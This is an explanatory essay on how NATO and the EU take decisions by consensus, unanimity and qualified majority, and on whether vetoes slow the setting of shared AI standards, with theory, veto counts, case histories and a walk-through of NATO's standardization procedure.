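# Can alliances that decide by unanimity set standards for AI and other fast-moving technologies quickly enough?

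## How NATO and the EU take decisions, and what a shared standard is

NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a defensive alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. The European Union (EU) is a union of 27 states whose common institutions make laws that apply in all of them. Twenty-three countries belong to both. In each body, a single government can block some decisions that all the others support, which can hinder attempts to set common rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Any NATO member can block any decision, while an EU member can do so only on a limited list of subjects, including foreign and security policy. Most EU laws pass by a weighted majority.

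AI systems change from month to month, and NATO and the EU have begun to write rules for them. Whether they can do so in time is disputed, partly because people mean different things by "consensus", "standard" and "in time".

### The North Atlantic Council and its committees

NATO's highest decision-making body is the North Atlantic Council, in which every ally has a seat. It is the only body that the founding treaty created, and only it can set up others, according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*. Ambassadors meet there at least once a week, on instructions from their capitals. Foreign ministers usually meet as the Council twice a year, defence ministers three times, and presidents and prime ministers occasionally at summits. The Council's decisions have the same force at every level.

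Most of the work happens below the Council, in a large network of committees and working groups. National experts travel to the Brussels headquarters every day to sit on them, and the consensus rule applies at each level, down to what NATO's *Committees* calls "the most obscure working group". Leo Michel, writing for the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, 2024), observes that most decision-making is over before an issue reaches the Council. So a member country can first block a draft AI standard in a group of specialists, and may have several more chances to block it as it moves up.

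### Consensus and the silence procedure

NATO decides by consensus, which means that a decision passes without a vote if no member objects. NATO calls this the sole basis of its decisions since 1949, but the rule is a custom. The treaty clearly prescribes a method only for inviting a new member, which requires "unanimous agreement" (Article 10). According to Michel, the alliance makes thousands of decisions a year, and only a tiny share of them concern enlargement.

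Delegates often cannot give their government's final position during a meeting. The Secretary General, NATO's most senior official, or the chair of the committee may then use the silence procedure, which runs like this:

1. The chair circulates the draft with a deadline.
2. An ally that objects "breaks silence", i.e. notifies NATO's staff in writing before the deadline.
3. If nobody has done so by then, the draft counts as agreed.
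4. If somebody has, the draft normally goes back to the relevant committee for more work.

By tradition NATO does not publish which ally objected, though allies sometimes leak it. The Secretary General can try to persuade a reluctant government but cannot overrule it.

NATO has no formal way to abstain. An ally with doubts either objects or keeps quiet, and keeping quiet is politically easier than voting yes. Greece kept quiet in 1999, when NATO was deciding on its air campaign over Kosovo, although Michel notes that polls showed 95% of the Greek public against the intervention. The campaign went ahead, and Greece was able to stay out of the combat missions because joining a consensus does not strictly oblige an ally to take part.

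Four years later three allies did break silence. With a war against Iraq approaching, NATO had to decide whether to plan for the defence of Turkey, Iraq's neighbour. France, Germany and Belgium objected. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the US Congress's research arm, they argued that such planning would amount to accepting that Iraq had obstructed UN weapons inspectors, and would serve as a pretext for war. The stand-off lasted several days, until Germany and Belgium agreed to move the request to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat. That committee quickly reached a consensus. (NATO dissolved it in 2010 and gave its work to the Council.) According to a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, NATO also occasionally decided by "consensus-minus-one" in the 1980s, with a couple of governments recording their reservations in footnotes.

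### How the EU's Council votes

The EU body comparable to NATO's Council is the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 governments meet. (The European Council is a separate body, where presidents and prime ministers meet.) Unlike NATO's Council, the Council of the EU votes, and only ministers may cast votes. The Council's *How does the Council vote?* describes three voting rules. A simple majority, 14 of 27, is used mostly for procedural matters. A qualified majority passes about 80% of EU legislation. Unanimity is required on subjects that governments regard as sensitive.

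A qualified majority requires votes in favour from at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), which together must have at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four states must vote against a proposal to block it, so three large countries cannot do so on population alone. The required share of states rises to 72% (20 of 27) when the proposal comes from neither the Commission (the EU's executive) nor the High Representative, who runs its foreign policy. These thresholds come from the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. The resulting law also binds the governments that lost the vote.

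Under unanimity, one vote against is enough to block a decision. The Council of the EU's *Unanimity* lists the subjects that require it, including foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, the long-term budget, the harmonisation of indirect taxes, and parts of justice and social policy. The list also covers ordinary lawmaking when ministers want to change a Commission proposal in a way the Commission will not accept.

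Abstention has opposite effects under the two rules. It counts as a vote against when a qualified majority is required, and it does not stop a unanimous decision. Suppose 27 governments consider a common rule that each must keep logs of what its AI systems do:

| How the 27 line up | Qualified majority | Unanimity | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 in favour, 3 against | Passes | Fails | Fails if any of the three objects |
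| 14 in favour, 13 abstain | Fails, one state short | Passes | Passes if the 13 stay silent |

The upper row is a small example of the usual argument for majority voting. The lower row is an extreme case, but it shows that a "unanimous" decision can pass with the support of only half the members.

Article 31 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* sets special rules for foreign and security policy. A government that abstains can add a formal declaration, which frees it from applying the decision but requires it to accept that the decision commits the Union. This is called constructive abstention. The decision is not adopted if the governments making such declarations amount to at least a third of the member states and hold at least a third of the population. *The European treaties offer untapped opportunities to overcome deadlocks* (Duval, 2026) treats this as an enlarged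 majority rule. Its author, Guillaume Duval of the Jacques Delors Institute, a think tank on European integration, reckons that 18 states with two-thirds of the population could commit the Union if the rest agreed to abstain. The treaty's wording is a little looser, because the abstainers must meet both thresholds to stop a decision. The ten smallest states could therefore abstain together without stopping it, though any one of them could instead block it by voting no.

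Article 31 already allows qualified majorities for a few foreign-policy decisions, such as those that carry out an earlier decision, although a government can block the vote by citing vital reasons of national policy. The European Council may extend the list by unanimity, under what lawyers call a passerelle, or footbridge, clause. The Commission addressed passerelle clauses in a non-binding proposal of October 2026 on preparing the EU for new members, which The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026) described. Neither the existing exceptions nor the passerelle clause covers decisions with military or defence implications. A common position on military AI under these rules would therefore need all 27 governments to agree or abstain.

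Michal Ovádek of University College London counted 48 vetoes on foreign policy, budgets and enlargement, 21 of them by Hungary and seven by Poland, according to *The unanimity trap*, an explainer by Heinz and Batista Cabanas for the broadcaster Euronews. The count leaves out proposals that nobody put forward because a veto was certain.

The EU also has a silence procedure for routine business. In July 2026 the country chairing the Council of the EU circulated draft replies to questions from members of the European Parliament. The Council's notice, *Simplified written procedure* (2026), gave governments until 16:00 on 27 July to object by email. If none objected, the replies would count as adopted.

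### Four things that people call a standard

If the members of an alliance agree that a human operator must always be able to switch off an AI system, they could put that agreement into any of four forms.

Governments could declare a shared standard as a political principle, stating jointly what they intend and leaving each country to work out how to do it. NATO did this in October 2021 with its six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI.

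Member countries could write a technical standard, which would fix the command that stops the system, the format of the signal and the longest delay allowed. NATO's *Standardization* defines a standard as a document of rules or guidelines for repeated use, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Standards are meant to let forces from different countries work together, which is called interoperability. NATO's cover ammunition sizes, rail gauges and the words that troops use with one another.

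They could set up a certification scheme, in which a body tests products or organisations against a standard and issues certificates to those that pass. NATO has done this with military units, which had to meet its standards before they could join its Response Force.

Members could also pass a binding law, with penalties for anyone who breaks it. The EU's AI Act is one example, and the Council adopted it by qualified majority.

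NATO's technical standards bind governments only loosely. A STANAG, or standardization agreement, records that member countries agree to implement a standard, and each may do so "in whole or in part, with or without reservation". Allies have agreed hundreds of them. A STANREC, or standardization recommendation, deals only with equipment and does not commit members to adopt it. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* describes the system as "basically voluntary", though allies can agree to make a particular standard mandatory. NATO also prefers civilian standards where usable ones exist, and takes them first from international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Because private companies build most AI, that preference could leave much of the drafting of AI standards to people outside the alliance.

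The EU's harmonised standards combine two of the four types. They are technical standards with a legal effect, because regulators presume that a product which follows one complies with the relevant EU law.

### What "quickly enough" means

"Quickly enough" contains three questions, and the evidence on them comes from different places.

The time taken to reach agreement runs from when members take up a subject to when they adopt a text. These dates are usually public, although the starting point is debatable because informal talks can go on for a long time before anyone proposes a draft.

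An agreed text is demanding if it obliges governments to do something they would not otherwise have done, and if others can tell when they fail to do it.

An agreed standard has no practical effect until armed forces train with it, buyers write it into contracts or testers check products against it. Each ally decides separately how soon to start using a NATO standardization agreement (STANAG).

NATO's spending pledge of June 2025 did not concern AI, but it shows that allies can agree quickly on a text and still disagree about what it requires. Donald Trump wanted allies to spend 5% of GDP on defence, and Spain refused. The wrangling between Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, took only several days, as Arab News' *NATO strikes spending deal, but Spain exemption claim risks Trump ire* reported. Spain signed off after the drafters changed "we commit"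 to "allies commit". Diplomats insisted that the pledge still applied to Spain, while government sources in Madrid said it covered only the countries that opted in. Rutte wrote to Sánchez that Spain would have "flexibility" in how it met its military targets, according to Fortune (2025). NATO had put the cost of those targets at 3.5% of GDP, with another 1.5% for related spending, but Sánchez immediately said that Spain would spend 2.1%.

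### Four positions on the veto

The debate over vetoes is older than AI, and most recent writing on it concerns Russia. Four positions in that debate also apply to technology.

- The veto is too slow: if every member must assent, the most reluctant government sets the pace, and it may be holding out to win something unrelated.
- Consensus works: Michel, in the FOI memo, grants that the rule slows some decisions, but he puts NATO's delays down mainly to political disagreement and sees no realistic alternative.
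- Majorities should decide: eleven EU governments, France and Germany among them, asked in September 2026 for more use of qualified majorities in foreign policy, as Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* reported.
- Lead nations should go first: one state or a small group acts and the others join or copy, much as the Atlantic Council contributor Torie Taussig urged in December 2026, when NATO's foreign ministers had failed to agree on a response to Russian attacks and Taussig, in the summary by EconoTimes' *NATO Should Not Wait for Consensus to Counter Russian Attacks* (2026), wanted the alliance to back single allies and voluntary coalitions.

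## The case that the veto makes alliances too slow

Most people who call the veto too slow are not writing about technology. They have in mind sanctions, aid to Ukraine and the admission of new members, where one government has held up all the others for weeks or years. Szép (2023), in *Making EU Foreign Policy More Effective*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie Europe, wrote that the EU's unanimity requirement "may be becoming obsolete" because crises call for prompt reactions. Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

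1. Every member must accept a common rule, so the rule arrives only when the most reluctant member is ready.
2. A member that can block a decision can charge for its consent, so some members will refuse even though they have no real objection to the text.
3. Once a rule exists, the same veto protects it from revision, even after the technology has changed.
4. AI developers and rival states carry on while the members bargain, so a late rule may fit systems that nobody uses any more.

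Economists and political scientists worked out much of the theory behind this between the 1960s and the early 2000s, without AI in mind.

### What a holdout can charge

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), the economists Buchanan and Tullock asked which voting rule a rational person would want for a group before knowing what the group would have to decide. They reasoned that this person would weigh two costs, both of which depend on *n*, the number of the group's *N* members who must agree to a decision.

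- The external cost, C(*n*), is the harm that the person expects from decisions that go against them. It falls as *n* rises and reaches zero only when *n* = *N*, since nobody has to consent to their own harm.
- The decision cost, D(*n*), is the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of all the bargains that never get made. It rises with *n*, and very steeply as *n* approaches *N*.

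The best rule has the lowest C(*n*) + D(*n*), and Buchanan and Tullock expected it to require less than unanimity for most public business.

The steep rise at the end comes from bargaining. When a majority is enough, a member who asks too much loses out because the others can turn to someone else. Unanimity gives each voter "a monopoly of an essential resource", their own consent, so each can try to capture the entire gain from the agreement, and the most stubborn do best. Buchanan and Tullock thought that the cost of bargaining might approach infinity in a group of substantial size.

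A later chapter of the same book, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, has an example from town planning. In some American towns, the owners of 20% of the nearby property could block a change in how someone used a piece of land, so an applicant needed the consent, or at least the silence, of the owners of the other 80%. A stubborn owner who was offered compensation would usually take it, for fear that too few neighbours would join the protest. If the applicant had needed every neighbour's consent, the same owner could have held out for the full value of the project.

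This supports the claim that unanimity is slow, but the two economists set some limits on it. They thought that rational parties would eventually agree, so unanimity would waste time and effort but not cause permanent deadlock. They expected agreement to take less time and effort in small groups and among people with similar values. They also thought that a person who stood to suffer severe damage from a group's decision would sensibly insist on something close to unanimity and accept the delay. That describes a government deciding whether to go to war much better than one deciding on the format of an AI test report.

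They also noted that members bargain less hard when less is at stake in each decision. An alliance could therefore get members' consent more easily by agreeing on a standard in small parts.

### Thirty-two chances to refuse

Suppose each of NATO's 32 members has a 98% chance of accepting a draft standard and decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.98³², or 52%. If each member's chance is 95%, it falls to 19%. For a draft to have a 90% chance of unanimous acceptance, each member would need about a 99.7% chance of accepting it.

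The result improves quickly if the alliance can ignore a few objectors:

| Objectors that the rule tolerates | Each member accepts with probability 0.98 | Each member accepts with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (consensus) | 52% | 19% |
| One | 87% | 52% |
| Two | 97% | 79% |
| Three | Over 99% | 93% |

Most of the difficulty comes from getting the last two or three members to agree. Agreement also gets harder as an alliance grows. If each member had an independent 95% chance of accepting a draft, NATO's 12 founders would all have accepted it 54% of the time.

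These figures are a poor guide to how often NATO actually fails to agree, because the assumptions behind them are wrong in three ways.

Governments consult one another, follow larger allies and dislike being the only objector, so their decisions are not independent. If the 32 allies decided in eight blocs of four, and each bloc accepted with probability 0.95, the draft would pass 66% of the time. If all 32 followed one leader, it would pass 95% of the time.

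Drafts also change after an ally breaks silence, and the next version will probably deal with the objection. Even if every new version had the same 19% chance as the first, it would take about five rounds on average to get one through. The calculation therefore suggests that agreement could take several rounds, not that the allies will fail to agree.

Finally, the other members can offer side payments to a holdout. These can save a draft that would otherwise fail, but the prospect of a payment also gives a government that was content with the text a reason to refuse it. The 0.98 therefore depends on what a government can gain by refusing as well as on the draft itself.

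### How far apart the members are

A different approach is based on what each member wants, not on chance. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before a policy can change. The "winset" is the set of proposals that all the necessary players prefer to the present policy. If it is small, only small changes are possible, and if it is empty, nothing can change.

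An alliance might want a rule on how many months armed forces must keep an AI system's logs. There is no common rule now, which amounts to a requirement of zero months. Each government has a preferred number and will accept any proposal closer to that number than zero is.

- Government A wants 12 months, so it accepts anything under 24.
- Government B wants 6 months and accepts anything under 12.
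- Government C wants 2 months and accepts anything under 4.

The winset is the range of figures all three governments accept, which is anything between zero and four months. If a fourth government joins and wants 10 months, the winset stays the same, because that government also accepts any figure under four. If it wants one month, the winset shrinks to figures under two. If it wants no rule at all, the winset is empty.

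Tsebelis proved in general that adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, and neither does moving two players further apart along the same line. The winset is the set of changes to the status quo that every veto player would accept. Neither change necessarily shrinks it, so thirty-two governments with similar aims may have as much room to agree as three. The theory therefore gives less support than people often suppose to the complaint that NATO has too many members, because the room to agree depends on the most distant member rather than the number of members.

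The theory also concerns how far a policy can move, and gives little basis for estimating how many months that takes. The two are indirectly linked, because members will not bother with a tiny improvement if negotiating it takes a lot of effort. But Tsebelis declined to treat slowness as a fault. In the later book *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis wrote that people will want a system that can change quickly if they dislike the present policy, and the opposite if they like it. On this account, quick change is valuable when, for example, an outside shock upsets something that had been working. Critics of the veto would say that AI is such a shock.

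### Rules that outlive their purpose

In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf tried to explain why the European Community, the EU's predecessor, seemed neither to advance nor to fall apart. He saw the same pattern in West Germany's federal system, where the national and regional governments had to agree on certain joint programmes. He argued that the pattern arose because the member governments took the central decisions themselves and had to take them unanimously.

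Scharpf doubted that the time and effort of bargaining, which Buchanan and Tullock described, mattered much here, because the member governments were few and knew roughly what the others wanted. He thought the problem was what happens when they fail to agree. If they cannot agree on a first common rule, each government remains free to act alone. Once a common policy exists, a single member that still prefers it can stop the others from changing or abolishing it, even if it no longer does what its makers intended.

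Scharpf's main example was the Community's farm policy. It guaranteed farmers high prices, partly at West Germany's insistence, which produced huge surpluses that taxpayers paid to store and sell. The governments had badly underestimated the cost, but when they discovered this, they could change the policy only by unanimous agreement. In 1984 they agreed to even a limited adjustment only after Britain threatened to leave and the farm policy faced bankruptcy.

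The problem is worse when members have also given up the right to act alone, because they may then be unable to agree on a common solution or to apply a national one. Scharpf thought a group could escape if its members tried to solve a common problem instead of bargaining for individual advantage, which they are more likely to do when they feel vulnerable to the same threat. He contrasted the European Community's disappointments with the record of NATO, which was "remarkably successful" by its own standards but was under undisputed American leadership.

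For AI, Scharpf's trap would take hold when a standard first needed updating. If the allies cannot agree on a first NATO standard for testing AI systems, each tests as it likes. If they agree on one in 2027 and cannot agree to update it in 2028, the 2027 text remains the standard, and a text on AI can become outdated within a year. But the trap also requires that leaving be impossible or very damaging. NATO's standards are mostly voluntary, so an ally can move beyond an outdated one. Allied forces' practices would then diverge, but that is a smaller problem than being unable to move at all. EU law does bind its members as Scharpf had in mind, but the EU can amend most of it by qualified majority. So neither organisation is fully in the trap on AI.

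### Counting vetoes in the EU

The best-known evidence that the veto makes alliances too slow is Michal Ovádek's count of 48 EU vetoes, 21 of them Hungarian. Heinz writes in *Is the EU's own veto right a leverage tool?* that the count starts in mid-2011, which works out to about three vetoes a year. Countries other than Hungary and Poland have far fewer vetoes. Greece, the Netherlands and Austria have two each in Heinz and Batista Cabanas's list.

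Ovádek's online trackers count reported cases of a government blocking an EU statement or decision. They rely mostly on public data, with some sources that he selects by hand. In a March 2025 post on a University College London blog, Ovádek put Hungary's total at 18, with nine of those since October 2023. The unanimity rule was the same throughout, so it cannot by itself explain why half of Hungary's vetoes fell in the year and a half before the post. The rule allowed Hungary to block decisions, but politics led it to do so more often.

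Szép cites a second count, from a report for the European Parliament, of at least 30 vetoes that stopped or delayed foreign and security policy measures between 2016 and 2022. That is about four a year, more than Ovádek's rate, even though Ovádek also includes budgets and enlargement. Some of the difference may be because the report includes delays.

Neither shows what share of decisions ran into a veto or how long each veto lasted, so one that a government drops after a week counts as much as one that it keeps up for years. Hungary has dropped several, and the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) notes that important member states have repeatedly talked it into withdrawing. In December 2023, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room for a "coffee break" so that the other leaders could open membership talks with Ukraine.

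Other omissions make the counts too low:

- A threat that works never becomes a veto. Ovádek calls the recorded vetoes the tip of the iceberg, because the EU often gives way beforehand or pays compensation, for example by releasing funds that it had withheld over breaches of the rule of law.
- Governments deny that they are trading. Patrick Müller of the University of Vienna told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that Hungary "tries to veil this link" between the decision it blocks and the concession it wants. To admit the link would weaken a government's leverage and expose it to legal and political trouble.
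- Some vetoes happen in informal settings, where, as Szép points out, researchers who work from open sources cannot see them.

Nobody knows how large the hidden part is. An outsider would find it even harder to compile such a list for NATO, because NATO does not publish which members broke silence.

Fiott and Tercovich (2023), in *Qualified majority voting in EU foreign policy*, a study for the European Parliament, examined four decisions in detail, drawing on 20 interviews. A single government blocked an EU statement on Hong Kong in 2021, but this did not affect the EU's restrictions on exports of security equipment. In September 2020 Cyprus delayed EU sanctions on Belarus because it wanted measures against Turkey at the same time; Britain, which had recently left the EU, acted sooner. In 2008 five members did not recognise Kosovo's independence, but the EU still sent a civilian mission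 there through constructive abstention. Between February and October 2022 all members agreed on eight packages of sanctions against Russia.

Fiott and Tercovich concluded that unanimity does not necessarily slow the EU down, but that when a government threatens or uses a veto, speed suffers most. This claim is narrower and better supported than the one critics of the veto usually make. The comparison with majority voting is weaker evidence, because they had to imagine how each case would have gone under that rule.

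A change of government can enlarge the winset in Tsebelis's model, and Hungary provided a partial test in 2026, when Péter Magyar replaced Orbán. In June, Euronews' *Magyar's EU summit debut signals Hungarian reset after change of guard* (2026) reported signs of a new approach. By September, Hungary had again vetoed a step in Ukraine's accession. Zoria's *Ukraine’s last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut* (2026) reported that in October Hungary let half of the remaining negotiations go ahead, after Ukraine had changed its rules on minority languages, but kept the last two blocks shut. The practice is not confined to Hungary. *Elkezdett ragadni az orbáni példa* (2026, roughly "Orbán's example has started to catch on"), in the Hungarian daily Népszava, pointed to recent separate deals by France, Luxembourg and Greece.

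### Sweden's wait to join NATO

Sweden's accession is the usual example of the veto slowing NATO down. Sweden applied together with Finland on 18 May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and became a member on 7 March 2024, almost 22 months later.

Turkey objected at once and stopped the Council from opening accession talks. It accused Sweden of sheltering members of Kurdish groups that it regards as terrorist, and wanted extraditions and an end to limits on arms exports. The veto in the Council lasted about six weeks, until Turkey, Sweden and Finland signed a memorandum on 28 June. The next day, NATO's leaders invited Sweden and Finland to join.

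Ratification took most of the remaining time. Every ally had to approve the accession protocol under its own constitution, which for most meant a vote in parliament. By the end of September 2022, 28 of the 30 allies had done so, leaving only Turkey and Hungary. Sweden tightened its anti-terrorism laws, and in July 2023 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked the EU to revive Turkey's application for membership. Turkey's parliament approved the protocol on 23 January 2024, and within days the US government cleared a sale of F-16 fighter jets that Turkey had long wanted. Hungary's parliament followed on 26 February, three days after Hungary agreed to buy four Gripen fighters from Sweden.

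The case fits the pattern Buchanan and Tullock describe, in which two governments withheld consent that nobody else could supply while others improved their offers. But it is a poor model for an AI standard. A majority vote in the Council would have saved six weeks at most, since the ratifications would still have been necessary, and a technical standard does not have to pass through 32 parliaments. Membership is also all or nothing, so the holdouts could not ask for a milder text and had to seek concessions on other matters. Allies that dislike a draft standard can ask for a change of wording or accept it with reservations.

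### Layers of approval

The complaint most relevant to AI comes from David Julazadeh, a retired lieutenant general who used to run capability development at Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command responsible for modernising its forces. In *NATO's capability development*, Julazadeh (2025) writes that even urgent requests for equipment that allies pay for jointly have to pass through several layers of approval, with delays "measured in years instead of months". These delays hold up AI tools that support commanders' decisions, among other technologies. He writes that NATO decides so late that some of the investments are obsolete before anyone has used them.

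The main example is NATO's fleet of AWACS radar aircraft. The allies debated for nearly a decade whether to keep them, replace them or move to something else. They launched a programme on the question in 2017, but it never progressed from a study to a structured effort to buy anything.

Julazadeh mentions consensus only twice, once as a cause of delay and once as a limit on reforms already under way, although people often cite this sort of evidence against the veto. He mostly blames redundant reviews, a culture that puts procedure before results and the lack of any one person responsible for delivery. He proposes enforceable deadlines, a senior official with the power to set priorities, closer links with national planning and faster ways to buy from industry, none of which would take away an ally's veto.

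Arnel David, a US Army colonel at NATO's military headquarters, and the political scientist Benjamin Jensen make much the same diagnosis in *NATO and Prototyping Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They describe delays of many years but do not mention the veto, and they want commanders to have money to try out commercial technology outside the normal programme.

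The two problems are connected, though, because the consensus rule applies at every layer. Removing three layers would eliminate 96 opportunities to object, and NATO could do it without changing the rule.

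## The case that consensus works, and how NATO passes a standard

Defenders of consensus usually begin with how much NATO's members differ. The United States has the most expensive armed forces in the world, and Iceland has none. Germany's parliament must approve sending troops to a conflict abroad, and Norway has long refused to host nuclear weapons in peacetime. NATO has no court to make a government obey, so an order from a majority would often achieve nothing.

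NATO presents its decisions as the collective will of all its members and argues that consensus can help them preserve their sovereignty. Michel (2024), in *NATO decision-making*, adds that the rule pushes allies towards diplomacy, because a government that wants something has to win over all the others. Small allies gain most from consensus. If one small country's law required a person to approve every strike that an AI system proposed, the other 31 allies could not vote to waive that requirement in a joint operation. The United States also gains, because its allies cannot outvote it on rules that would fall mainly on American AI companies.

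Allies can decline to apply a NATO standard, so an ally needs a veto only over standards that would do harm if other countries used them.

Critics see the differences among members as the problem. The Atlantic Council's *NATO’s decision process has an Achilles’ heel* points out that enlargement has brought in formerly neutral states and former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

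Defenders also argue that governments keep rules they have agreed to, because a government that helped write a text cannot complain that others imposed it, and its officials already know what it requires. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Nobody seems to have compared how well allies follow consensus decisions with how well they follow majority decisions they opposed, and NATO has almost no such majority decisions to study. Spain's response to the 2025 spending pledge also shows that a government can join a consensus and immediately dispute what it agreed to.

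### The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001

The best-known example of quick consensus in NATO is its first use of Article 5, the treaty clause that treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all. The ambassadors of all 19 allies agreed to invoke it by the evening of 12 September 2001, the day after al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington, and a majority vote could hardly have been quicker.

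The ambassadors made their decision conditional on proof that the attack had come from abroad. American officials presented the evidence on 2 October, and NATO's Secretary General, George Robertson, then confirmed that Article 5 applied. Two days later the allies agreed on eight measures, including sharing more intelligence and opening their airspace to American military flights.

The example is a weaker guide to AI standards than it looks. In September 2001 the allies used a text they had negotiated in 1949. It obliges each of them only to take "such action as it deems necessary", so a government could agree without knowing what it would later do. An AI standard has to be written from scratch, and it is of little use unless it is specific. People also remember the 2001 decision because it was fast, but seventeen months later the same consensus rule produced the stand-off over planning for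 Turkey's defence.

As in that stand-off, NATO has sometimes avoided a French veto by moving the decision to another committee. The Atlantic Council notes that the alliance often took military decisions in its Military Committee when France had no seat there. This only works if the reluctant ally is absent from some committee, and France has since rejoined the Military Committee.

### From a proposal to a draft

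NATO's routine procedure for technical standards is a better guide to what would happen to a draft AI standard. A directive called AAP-03 sets out the procedure, and NATO (2022) issued the current version on 17 October 2022. A catalogue of NATO standards from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, dated August 2026, still lists that version as in force, so NATO had probably not replaced it by then. The directive governs standards on subjects ranging from fuel to 5G networks (STANAG 5665).

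The procedure has seven phases:

1. Somebody identifies a need for a standard.
2. The allies confirm the need, and a committee commissions the work.
3. A working group finds or writes the standard.
4. The allies ratify it, if it is a STANAG, or approve it, if it is a STANREC.
5. The NATO Standardization Office issues it, which NATO calls promulgation.
6. The allies put it into use.
7. A working group reviews it.

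Suppose several allies use AI software to pick out vehicles in drone video. Each tests the software differently, so none can rely on another's results. A test centre in one of these countries wants a common method.

Anyone with an interest in the subject may submit a proposal. It goes to a tasking authority, a senior NATO committee with the power to commission standards. The committee's staff then ask every ally whether it sees the same need and whether it can spare experts for the work. If the answers are discouraging, the committee drops the idea.

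NATO's leaders can also start the process themselves, for example at a summit. The committee then cannot reject the need, because the allies have already endorsed it, and decides only who will do the work, how and when. A sentence on AI testing in a summit declaration would therefore remove one chance for an ally to refuse.

The committee next approves a "standardization task", which names the working group, the deadline and a custodian responsible for the draft. The committee also chooses the type of document. A common test method would become a STANAG because it would help forces work together, while a list of useful practices that doesn't affect interoperability would become a STANREC.

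The committee also sets the promulgation criteria, the level of ratification the standard needs before NATO issues it. Under AAP-03, it considers how urgent the standard is, which allies contribute most to the capability and how the standard will affect interoperability. For the drone software, it might require 16 ratifications, including those of the five allies that fly the most drones. A NATO standard therefore does not need ratification by all 32 allies. But the committee works by consensus, so one ally could still block the task or hold out for stricter criteria.

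The working group has to look for a ready-made text before it writes one. AAP-03 puts its options in order:

1. adopt a standard from outside NATO;
2. modify an existing NATO standard;
3. write one together with a civilian standards body;
4. draft a new NATO standard.

Because NATO prefers civilian standards, the group might adopt an ISO standard on how to document test data, add its own rules on smoke, snow and camouflage, and put both under one STANAG. This saves drafting time, but allies still have to ratify the package, and ISO decides when to revise its part.

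If the group writes its own text, the custodian circulates drafts until the members agree. If they have not agreed by the deadline, the chair must report the reasons to the committee. The committee can then give new instructions, drop the work, or approve the latest draft, with or without changes, if it is mature enough. So a single expert cannot hold up a draft in the working group indefinitely, although that expert's government can object again in the committee.

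Drafting takes time even when nobody obstructs it. According to NATO, a working group with specialists from nine countries spent 18 months on a code for the airworthiness of drones, even though it started from an existing standard for crewed aircraft. The member countries then had to consider whether to approve the code as a STANAG.

However, allies can try out a standard before they ratify it. Janes reports that STANAG 4817, a set of standards for controlling uncrewed vessels and underwater vehicles, was still awaiting ratification when forces used it in Task Force X Baltic, a NATO operation in the Baltic Sea. Allies could test a draft AI standard in the same way, without waiting for the slowest of them to reply.

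### Six possible replies

Once the committee has approved the draft for ratification, it sets a deadline and the NATO Standardization Office sends the text to every ally. Officials can ratify a technical standard without going to parliament. In Estonia, the chief of the defence forces' headquarters signs the decision, under Kaitsevägi's *NATO standardimisdokumentide menetlemise juhend Kaitseväes* (2026), the Estonian Defence Forces' guide to handling NATO standards. A lead unit first studies what the standard would require and what resources it would need. The guide also ended the practice of seeking the defence ministry's agreement before each decision, which shortened Estonia's part of the process without any change to NATO's rules.

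Each ally chooses one of six replies. The last column of this table shows how the 32 allies might respond to the drone-software standard.

| Reply | What it means | Counts towards the criteria? | Allies in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | The ally agrees and gives a timetable | Yes | 9 |
| Ratifying and implementing, with reservations | It agrees in general and gives a timetable, but lists parts that it will not fully apply | Yes | 3 |
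| Ratifying, future implementation | It agrees but cannot yet give a date | Yes | 4 |
| Ratifying, future implementation, with reservations | It agrees in general, lists exceptions and cannot yet give a date | Yes | 2 |
| Not ratifying | It does not agree with the text | No | 3 |
| Not participating | It lacks the equipment, the staff to study the text or the wish to take part | No | 4 |
| (No reply by the deadline) | | No | 7 |

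If 18 allies ratify a draft standard and the five main drone users are among them, the draft meets its criteria, even though the other 14 have not ratified it. Those 14 can ratify later, and any ally can change its reply at any time.

"Not ratifying" counts as an abstention unless the ally also objects to promulgation. A single objection stops the process and sends the draft back to the committee, however many other allies have ratified.

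A government can refuse a standard without objecting to it, which weakens the argument that the most reluctant member sets the pace. In the earlier example of a rule on keeping AI logs, a government that wanted no rule at all left the others with nothing they could agree on. Under AAP-03 that government could answer "not participating", and the others could adopt a rule among themselves, though they would not have its logs. The critics are still right about a government that would be harmed by the others' standard, perhaps because its own companies sell a rival test method, or one that wants something in exchange for not objecting.

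### Ten working days

If the replies meet the criteria and nobody has objected, the NATO Standardization Office asks the allies to agree to promulgate the standard under a silence procedure of ten working days. A single objection stops the standard, and the committee must decide what to do next. If no ally objects, the Office's director signs a letter and the standard comes into force, either at once or on a common date if all forces have to change over together.

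Those ten days are the only fixed waiting period on the normal route from a proposal to a finished standard. The committee sets the deadlines for drafting and ratification. If it allowed 18 months for drafting, as long as the drone code took, and six months for ratification, the final silence procedure would take about 2% of the total time. Allies could speed up an AI standard much more by shortening drafting and ratification.

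A draft can also stall without any objection. When too few allies ratify, the committee can extend the deadline, send the text back to the working group or give up. If it does none of these for six months, the Standardization Office sends a warning, then withdraws the draft after six more months. A draft can therefore sit idle for up to a year after the deadline.

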